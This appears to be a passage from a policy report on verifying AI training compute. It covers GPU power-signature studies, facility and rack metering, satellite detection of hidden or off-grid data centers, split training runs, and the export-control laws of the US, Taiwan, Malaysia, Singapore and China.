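Several recent studies tested whether software can recognise training from electrical measurements. They differ mainly in where the sensor was.

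In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They tried 20 families of disguises over five rounds and improved their classifier after each round.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, then 680 more recordings of disguised training. The update to the model's parameters stood out more than any other part of training, because memory speed limits that step and the chip draws less power.

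Both classifiers learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded an H200's supply current only during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. With this method, the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training, but Kimpson tested it with only one small model.

For the facility meter, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center in which one training run used 90 percent of the power for AI work. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes.

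| Study | Sensor | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 to 87 percent accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's cable | 97 percent accuracy | 48 to 88 percent detected, or at least 98 with an extra test for parameter updates |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's cable | At least 99.9 percent of training recordings flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
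| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96 percent of runs detected in five minutes | 87 percent of runs detected within a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. With the disguise that worked best in the facility simulation, a very small model needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

Results from single chips look better than results from a real site would, because the number of false alarms grows with the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, as they should during a large training run.

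Kimpson's method also requires a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and later miss it without warning. The verifier should therefore control what runs during the recording, and later test the monitor with known training. A corrupted monitor may still pass that test by recognising ordinary training, but miss a disguised run.

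A facility meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In the simulation, detection fell to 33 percent when the meter took only one reading a second. The method detects any regular rhythm in power use, whether or not it comes from training. Servers that process large batches of documents overnight could set it off, and so could a GPU's own power controller. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for the operator's records, not proof of a violation.

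The simulation also covered runs that used as little as 20 percent of the power, and the method detected all of them. A 10 MW run at a 1 GW site would use only 1 percent of the site's power. Nobody seems to have tested the method on a run that small, so it might also miss the run that energy accounting is most likely to miss. Metering each hall separately would make the run a much larger share of the metered power.

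### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because generating attempts at a task uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers does, and the parameter updates come only afterwards.

None of these studies settles whether a meter could tell the two apart. Gargiulo and Kulp tested ordinary fine-tuning and two variations of it. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of training do not include reinforcement learning, and the facility simulation covers only training in lockstep. Kimpson's experiment, which comes closest, hid training periods of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among periods of serving, and the monitor detected every complete one. If the same chips generate the attempts and update the model, a probe on each chip would probably detect the updates.

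Developers can split reinforcement learning between chips that generate text and chips that update the model. The generating chips might do most of the computing, and their power use would look like that of servers answering customers. Power use that stays high overnight is one clue, since customers send fewer requests at night while reinforcement learning can continue at full speed. Large overnight batches of ordinary work would look the same, though, so the verifier would have to re-run samples of the work or see where the generated text goes.

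A rule should state whether generating attempts counts as training. If generating them counts, a meter that detects only the weight updates could miss most of the training FLOP.

### Smoothing removes the signal

Utilities want data centers to get rid of these power swings. The danger is greatest when a regular swing matches the natural frequency of a generator shaft or a long transmission line, according to Choukse and colleagues. In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused a grid oscillation of about 200 MW, and a large training job could cause a bigger one. A utility might therefore limit fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 hertz, a range that includes all the frequencies at which training makes power use swing. An operator that meets such a limit also hides its training from a meter at the site boundary, even if it doesn't intend to.

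Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to smooth the load:

- Software can give the chips filler calculations whenever their power drops. The version they built slowed training by less than 5 percent.
- NVIDIA's GB200 can keep each GPU's power above a set minimum, up to 90 percent of its rating. In a simulation based on the recording from the H100 racks, this used 10.5 percent more energy.
- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations, with little waste.

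They recommend combining storage in the racks with smoothing by the GPUs.

Filler also makes compute accounting harder. If smoothing adds 10.5 percent to the energy use of a site that draws 1 GW in total, the filler accounts for about 95 MW, nearly ten times the 10 MW in the earlier example. Choukse and colleagues point out that the filler could be a useful, low-priority job. A verifier should therefore treat it as declared work and check it like any other program.

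Partial smoothing may have little effect on detection. In the facility simulation, removing half of the signal at its main frequency reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. But removing 90 percent or more cut it to between 45 and 63 percent when the smoothing matched the usual rhythm of training.

If a large battery smooths the power draw, the verifier can put a meter between the battery and the racks, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be inside them too.

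Smoothing by the GPU is harder for the verifier to deal with, because the chip's own power stays nearly level. A probe on its cable might still detect finer fluctuations, but the probe experiments did not test this, because they used the H200, which is older than the GB200 and lacks the feature. The verifier could ask the operator to turn smoothing off in a few racks chosen without notice, too few to disturb the grid. The GB200 also records how much it has used the feature, because heavy use wears the chip out. The operator would need to explain a high count at a site that supposedly only answers customers' queries.

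### Where to put the sensors

A sensor close to the chip gives better evidence, but it also reveals more secrets and is harder to protect.

| Place | Precision | Secrecy | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Best for recognising the type of work | Can reveal details of the model | The operator controls the chip's own readings, and a separate probe needs a sealed server |
| Rack | Good for counting chip-hours, and for the rhythm of training if smoothing takes place outside the rack | Reveals how busy each rack is | An extra cable could bypass the meter |
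| Building | Includes cooling unless metered separately, and shows only large runs | Reveals little beyond total activity | A few meters are easy to guard, but generators inside could bypass them |
| Substation | Site total, and very large runs if the meter is fast enough | Reveals least | The utility controls the meter, but it misses on-site generation |

Electricity measurements can reveal a developer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's structure and parameters from electrical and magnetic signals. A verifier can reduce this risk by measuring less often. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000. To protect the remaining data, Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers read their instruments on site while the owner watches, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could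 also open a random sample of the measuring devices to check that they don't record anything else.

Rack meters seem the best choice for compute accounting. A 1 GW site has about 4,000 Vera Rubin racks, so the verifier would need thousands of meters instead of hundreds of thousands of chip probes. Probes on a random sample of chips could then help check what kind of work the racks are doing.

Inspectors can also check the meters against each other. The rack readings in a hall, plus known losses, should add up to the reading on the hall's supply. In a hall that draws 25 MW, a 1 percent discrepancy is about the power of one Vera Rubin rack, so an extra cable feeding ten racks would be easy to notice. At a 1 GW site, the same ten racks would make up only 0.2 percent of the total. A hidden generator could feed racks without affecting either reading, so inspectors should also look for unmetered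 generators and compare the electricity use with the heat that the cooling system removes.

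## Hidden, off-grid and divided computing sites

Inspectors can install meters only at sites they know about. A developer who wanted to avoid inspection might hide a site, generate its own electricity, or divide a training run among buildings too small to attract attention. The amount of computing a developer could hide in these ways depends largely on how large a site can be while still looking like any other building.

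### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten consider this question for sites of four sizes. The table summarises their conclusions and uses their rule of 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The computation column assumes 8-bit numbers and 35 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Computation in 30 days | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
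| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Satellites should find it | Difficult to hide, but a verifier can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Satellites should find most | A verifier can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Looks like a hospital or supermarket | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Nothing distinctive outside | No realistic chance from outside |

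The smallest site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling units look like ordinary packaged air conditioners, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. It would still perform 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, in less than six months.

Smaller sites also mean more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Twenty inspection teams, each visiting one site a week, could cover 1,325 sites in 66 weeks. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW, and the same teams would need almost 29 years to visit 30,000. Millions of American businesses also draw around 100 kW.

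Other search methods also have limits. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but a government can close its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site's cooling equipment, but they are useful only where someone already suspects a site. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

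The table's figures would change with other chips. For 10 MW of computing equipment, a Chinese site with Huawei chips (described below) has about 4,800 H100-equivalents, compared with the 28,000 calculated earlier for Rubin GPUs. If satellites can't find sites below 10 MW, an evader with the newest chips can hide almost three times as much computing as the table suggests.

### One small study behind the 10 MW limit

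The 10 MW figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer (2025) designed to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They caution that this is a single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but intelligence agencies with better images might find smaller sites.

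A perfect score on a small sample is also limited evidence of a program's accuracy. If a program finds all of 30 large sites, for example, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90 percent. False alarms matter too, because the United States has around six million commercial buildings. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false leads.

Satellite searches for data centers rely mostly on visible cooling equipment, which even a fairly large site can lack for now. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything, and Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

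### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a lead, such as a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free, low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land. They then bought sharper images and compared the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

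Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The researchers estimate the site's size from the cooling equipment. At Google's site in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which allows a check:

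144,480 ÷ 3 gallons per minute per ton of cooling × 4.396 kW per ton ≈ 212 MW

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of the electricity demand of computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Its researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated a demand of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

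Permits help to correct such mistakes. Besides the generators, they can list the planned buildings and the owner's name. But plans change, and many local governments outside the United States don't publish permits. Images help in both cases because they show what is there.

Outsiders can also monitor a site in a country that doesn't admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land, to August 2026, when it had an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite cameras often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning cooling fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. The researchers used these streaks as part of their evidence that buildings were running. But Huawei's campus opened with an official ceremony, so we can learn little from it about the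 chances of finding a secret one.

### What the public counts cover

Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's figures as 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner and 15 percent are at identified sites. All three figures need some correction.

The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, and the number of physical chips may be quite different. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI also expects the stock to grow about threefold in 2026, as it did in 2025, so the total could be near 60 million by now.

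Epoch AI estimated each company's share of 15.7 million chips from NVIDIA's revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending, without tracing individual chips. The estimates are useful for deciding whom to audit, because Epoch AI finds that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But they can't serve as an inventory, and they also attribute rented chips to the cloud company and leave out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites research suggesting that smugglers took more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips to China in 2024.

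Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster someone could be hiding. But Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one honest owner, 1.4 million, is larger than the entire unaccounted-for stock.

The 15 percent figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, the catalogue had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing equipment. It now covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, though the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent.

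Most of that is probably not hidden. The catalogue mainly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many below 100 MW. Its coverage is also sparse outside the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, which it attributes to the limits of open sources.

### The turbines at xAI's data centers

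Utility records are least useful for sites that generate their own power. According to Benson and Surbella, developers are building many large new training sites with gas turbines that aren't connected to the grid. They consider this a stopgap until the utility can supply the site, but a training run can finish long before then.

The best-documented case is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI began building in 2024. The site had a grid connection but needed more power than the local utility could provide. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes xAI's on-site turbines, counted 35 of them in its aerial photographs. That was more than twice the number previously disclosed, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

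Musk's AI data center in Memphis had 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW, or about 12 MW each, and no air permit for them. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running. An ordinary photograph couldn't show how many were running, so the group investigating the site returned with a thermal camera. Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reports that at least 33 turbines were hot. The 18 turbines missing from the mayor's count had a capacity of around 217 MW, enough for a site with more than 100,000 H100s.

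The county later granted a permit for 15 turbines. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that thermal images from 1 July 2025 showed 24 still on site. Some may have been spares or awaiting removal, so the nine extra turbines are weaker evidence than the earlier count of hot turbines.

A similar dispute followed over Colossus 2, whose turbines stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The US Environmental Protection Agency said on 15 January 2026 that such turbines need permits, according to DroneXL (2026), but thermal images taken almost two weeks later showed at least 15 running. Mississippi's regulator considered them portable and therefore exempt.

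The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI, alleging that it was running 27 turbines there without a permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. On 30 October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

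The two sites suggest that a small group with access to an aircraft can find a large error in the official account. But the data centers' locations were already public, and the turbines stood in the open. The missing permits in Mississippi came from a disagreement about the law, so a verifier can't assume that a site without a permit has no turbines. The verifier should also search the surrounding area, including across state borders, because a power plant doesn't have to be next to the servers.

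Thermal images don't show who is using the computers either. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a change that would not be visible from the air.

### Records that remain without a utility

Where regulators do require an air permit, it can list a site's machines and require records of how they run. The Memphis permit requires xAI to record every time a turbine starts or stops, which gives a rough history of the site's power use. Epoch AI also used turbine permits to estimate the size of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, according to TechSpot.

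Gas supply is harder to avoid. A turbine that converts 35 percent of its fuel into electricity needs the following amount to supply 100 MW:

100 MW ÷ 0.35 × 24 hours ≈ 6,900 MWh of gas a day

That is about 640,000 cubic metres, enough for more than 100,000 average American homes. A site of this size would normally need its own pipeline connection, which the pipeline company would plan and meter. In the United States, interstate pipeline companies must also publish the daily volumes scheduled for their delivery points. Pipelines that stay within one state often don't, so a verifier would have to ask for their records.

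A 10 MW site would need only about three tanker trucks of liquefied gas a day, which could pass for deliveries to a factory. Gas records therefore become much weaker evidence at about the same site size as satellite images do.

Records of turbine deliveries could fill part of the gap. A few companies make most large turbines, but the units in Memphis averaged only 12 MW, and more firms build turbines of that size. Some are mounted on trailers and move from one customer to the next, so a factory's record of the first buyer may be years out of date. The verifier would also need rental contracts and maintenance records.

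None of these records would cover a data center that took power from an existing factory with its own power plant, because the plant would already have a permit and a fuel supply. The best clue might be a fall in the factory's production with no fall in its fuel use.

### Training divided among several sites

A developer can also avoid a per-site threshold by dividing a training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to normally take place in a few large data centers, but they expect someone breaking an agreement to spread them out. They suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips each could complete a large run together, so a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

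The number of sites depends on how much efficiency the developer loses:

Sites = chips needed at one site ÷ (chips per site × share of efficiency kept)

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 30 days takes about 55,700 H100s computing with 8-bit numbers. If dividing the run among sites caused no loss of efficiency, the developer would need 12 sites of up to 5,000 chips. If it kept 83 percent of the efficiency, it would need 14. The two extra sites would each use about 6.5 MW for their servers.

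With Vera Rubin racks, the same run needs about 32 MW, including overhead. Four sites of 8 MW would be enough, or four of just under 10 MW if they ran at 83 percent efficiency. Each site would be too small for Clymer's program to recognise and far below the 50 MW and 75 MW thresholds in American grid rules.

The 83 percent figure comes from a small training run. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s in several countries. It reported 83 percent utilization when the chips were on three continents and 96 percent when all were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the strictest proposed limit. The utilization figures don't account for any loss in model quality from exchanging updates less often.

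Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a larger Chinese research network that connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure is a promotional claim relayed on a company blog and is weak evidence about frontier training. However, the network has 55,000 km of optical fibre, which suggests that a government could give its sites much better connections than Prime Intellect had.

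Fast connections between sites might reveal that they are working together, because someone has to supply the cables. But low-communication training would need 13.1 MB/s in the earlier Llama example, which an ordinary business internet connection can carry, so telecom records would show nothing unusual.

Dividing a run among several sites gives a verifier more chances to catch the evader. If a verifier has a 20 percent chance of finding any one site, and the chances are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of finding at least one of four and a 96 percent chance with 14. If the chance per site is only 5 percent, these figures fall to 19 and 51 percent. More sites also mean more technicians who know about them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work, and these methods don't depend on a building's size.

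A rule can close the legal part of the gap by adding up all the computing one developer controls, wherever it is. The verifier must still find the undeclared sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Cryptocurrency mining offers a test of whether a powerful state can find scattered computers by their electricity use. China began closing Bitcoin mines in May 2021 and banned mining completely that September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses, put China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing at a little under half in spring 2021. Its estimate fell to zero in July and August, returned to about 22 percent in September, and was still 21 percent in January 2022.

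A fifth of the Bitcoin network used perhaps 2 or 3 GW at the time, as much as hundreds of 10 MW sites would use. The Cambridge researchers thought miners had survived by spreading into small operations and using off-grid electricity. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was again about 14 percent.

These miners operated in a country where state-owned companies run almost the whole grid. However, some local officials may have known about the mines and tolerated them, particularly in regions with surplus electricity. Mining may therefore have persisted because of weak enforcement as much as poor detection.

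Mining is also easier to scatter than training, because each machine can work almost independently and stop at any time without spoiling the others' work. But miners have to connect to a worldwide network to get paid, which let the Cambridge researchers estimate how many remained. A secret training run needs no such connection, so if a ban on training failed to the same extent, outsiders might not find out.

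### Soviet uranium and the Urals power grid

During the Cold War, the CIA had more success with a much larger target, the Soviet plants that enriched uranium for weapons. They used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses so much electricity that American analysts could estimate a plant's production from its power supply.

In *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), the CIA officer Henry Lowenhaupt describes how a colleague, Charles Reeves, estimated the electricity supply of Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals. In 1958, Reeves studied a photograph in a Soviet magazine that showed the control room of the regional grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. He identified the power stations and lines with the help of newspapers, technical articles and other intelligence, then worked out how much electricity was left for the nuclear plants. The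 estimate for the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk was around 1,000 MW.

The case suggests that a government can measure a very large undeclared load without the utility's cooperation. It provides little evidence about a 10 MW site, whose load would have been smaller than the uncertainty in Reeves's estimate.

Analysts also had to estimate how much enriched uranium the electricity could produce. Diffusion takes roughly 2,500 kWh for each separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, so 1,000 MW could produce about 3.5 million units a year. Modern centrifuges need only about 50 kWh per unit and could do the same work with 20 MW. The Soviet Union began using centrifuges on an industrial scale in the 1960s and kept them secret for decades. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would have greatly underestimated how much enrichment each megawatt could support. Similarly, a verifier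 who assumed that a hidden site used H100s when it had Rubin GPUs would greatly underestimate its computing power per megawatt.

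## Which governments can compel the records

Most of the records a verifier would want belong to private companies and utilities, so the verifier can count on getting them only if a government can compel the holder to produce them. For AI servers, several governments may each have authority over part of the records. A rack might contain chips that an American company designed, come from a Taiwanese company's factory in Mexico, pass through a reseller in Singapore and end up in a Malaysian data center. For each record, the verifier has to know who can demand it, who may share it abroad and who can punish a false one.

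### How far American export law reaches

American export controls follow the goods, so they can apply to a sale between two foreign companies. They cover a product that meets any of these conditions:

- It comes from the United States, wherever it is now.
- It is a foreign product in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25 percent.
- A foreign factory made it with certain American technology, software or machines. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.

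The foreign direct product rule matters most for AI. NVIDIA designs its GPUs in the United States and TSMC makes them partly on American machines, so the rule covers a GPU that has never left Asia and the server that contains it. If Quanta builds a server in Taiwan and sells it to a Malaysian company that resells it to a buyer in China, both sales fall under American law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule still applies to advanced chips worldwide after a major revision in November 2026.

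The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces U.S. export controls. Companies, including those outside the United States, have to keep their export records for five years and produce them on request. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

An American official can't search a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's consent. Foreign assemblers cooperate largely because the United States could cut off their supply of chips. The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Such a listing would severely damage Foxconn but have little effect on a shell company that has already delivered its servers.

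### Rented computing

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

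Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

At 35 percent of their 8-bit peak speed, 758 H100s could do about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so the threshold is close to the strictest limit in the proposed agreements. A single Vera Rubin rack, with a score of at least 10 million, almost reaches the threshold. The rule adds up the computing at linked data centers, so a company can't avoid it just by dividing the work between connected buildings. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, and a verifier would have to check that customers who claimed this exemption qualified for it.

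The rule should also produce new records. Data centers have to investigate who owns their customers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless they go to a company with American headquarters or an American parent, in which case the supplier has to report the shipment instead. BIS could compile these licences and reports into a fairly complete list of new chips in the five countries.

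### Where American authority stops

The largest gap is inside the United States, because export law produces no record of a server that a factory in Texas builds for a data center in Texas. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and much of it is in the United States. The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, has long let the Commerce Department compel companies to answer surveys about their industries. In 2024, the department proposed a rule under the act to collect quarterly reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters, but never adopted it.

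American authority over Chinese chips is mostly theoretical. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of its rules, because their production relied on American technology. That warning may discourage foreign buyers, but it doesn't give anyone access to Huawei's sales records.

American policy also changes quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, and with it a record of many large chip sales. A new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS has now formally withdrawn it. Companies spent the following year unsure which requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS clarified that a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence even if it operated in another country, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements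 extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

### Taiwan

Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers, so Taiwan's law may matter as much as America's. In June 2026, however, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors in the Flying Tiger Tech case therefore had to rely on the false documents.

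Under a document offence, people can be charged for lying about a shipment, but not for the shipment itself. If Flying Tiger Tech had declared that the servers were going to China, Supermicro would presumably have refused the order, but Taiwanese prosecutors would have had much less to charge anyone with. Such offences still help a verifier because they make it risky to lie about the buyer or the destination.

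In October, Taiwan's government said it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that smugglers will face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both. The fine is about a third of the price of one server in the EarthMade case, so the prison term is the main deterrent. The economics minister linked the change to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States.

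These controls had not taken effect by mid-October, and in early November Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, still described Taiwan as preparing to tighten its rules. Once the controls apply, Taiwan could require exporters to name the final user of each server before shipping it from Taiwan. Servers that Taiwanese companies build in Mexico or Texas would probably remain outside this system unless Taiwan also copies the US foreign direct product rule.

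Taiwan also has a list of foreign companies that exporters need permission to supply, and it does not fully match the American list. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) describes a researcher's proposal to close the gaps. Taiwan would review the companies that the United States listed before 2022, without automatically copying every American decision.

### Malaysia and Singapore

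Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country, which gives customs officers a legal reason to seize servers. In June 2026, they stopped 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later shipment with a similar false label.

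However, only honest exporters apply for permits, and the permit rule gives Malaysia no record of which chips have arrived and stayed. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that on 1 December the trade minister told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys AI chips in the country, and that Malaysia had asked the United States for the importers' names. The ministry does know of 117 approved data center projects, and planned to notify all of them of the new American requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). But a list of projects doesn't show which chips each one has.

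American law keeps companies' export information confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release it in the national interest, so whether Malaysia gets the names is mostly a political decision.

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It prosecutes fraud instead. According to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, two defendants allegedly told Dell and Supermicro that they would not pass the servers on to unauthorised companies. If that was a lie, the two American sellers were the victims, and Singapore can punish it without a law on chips.

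An executive whom Singapore charged in November faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each of 41 counts, according to *Nvidia chips fraud* (Ler, 2026).

Fraud law depends on a false statement and on evidence from the company that received it. It may also be harder to use if the seller's own staff knew the truth, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro-linked case. Singapore asked for information about Supermicro to compare with its own findings, but its home affairs ministry said the United States had provided little help (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Singapore's prime minister said the two countries were working on a mechanism to enforce the American controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

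These governments are friendly and all say they want to stop diversion, yet they had trouble exchanging basic sales records. A verification agreement should therefore require countries to share specific records by a deadline, because a general promise to cooperate may produce very little.

### Makers of power equipment

No government appears to require the makers of transformers, switchgear or generators to report orders from data centers. Export controls rarely help, because ordinary power equipment doesn't usually need a licence unless the buyer is under sanctions. Customs papers list the type of goods, the value and the importer, but a transformer's importer may be a distributor who hasn't yet decided where the transformer will go.

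Governments can still obtain these companies' records for other purposes. In 2007, the European Commission fined a group of mostly European and Japanese companies about €750 million for running a cartel in gas-insulated switchgear, which substations use. The investigation began after one member, ABB, reported the cartel in return for immunity. The case suggests regulators can reconstruct years of orders in several countries once they suspect an offence. But ordering a transformer isn't an offence, so a verifier would need a new law to get the same information routinely.

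The nearest existing powers differ by country:

- The United States could send equipment makers a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act.
- Japan's economic security law of 2022 lets ministries ask companies about the supply of designated critical products, which include large batteries. South Korea has had a broadly similar supply chain law since 2024.
- The European Union requires reports from data center operators, but not from the companies that supply their equipment.
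- China's government can get records from its manufacturers with little difficulty, especially the state-owned ones.

Laws could also prevent companies from sharing the records abroad. A French law of 1968 forbids companies to hand over commercial documents as evidence for foreign proceedings except through an official channel, such as one set up by treaty. Schneider Electric and Legrand are French, so an American verifier that wrote to them directly might get no answer even if they wanted to help.

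### China

China can produce most of what a large training site needs. Huawei designs AI chips, IEIT Systems and Sugon assemble servers, and Chinese factories make transformers, batteries and cooling equipment. State-owned companies also run almost the whole grid. For instance, the Horinger campus that Epoch AI followed by satellite is in a region where the government of Inner Mongolia owns the grid company.

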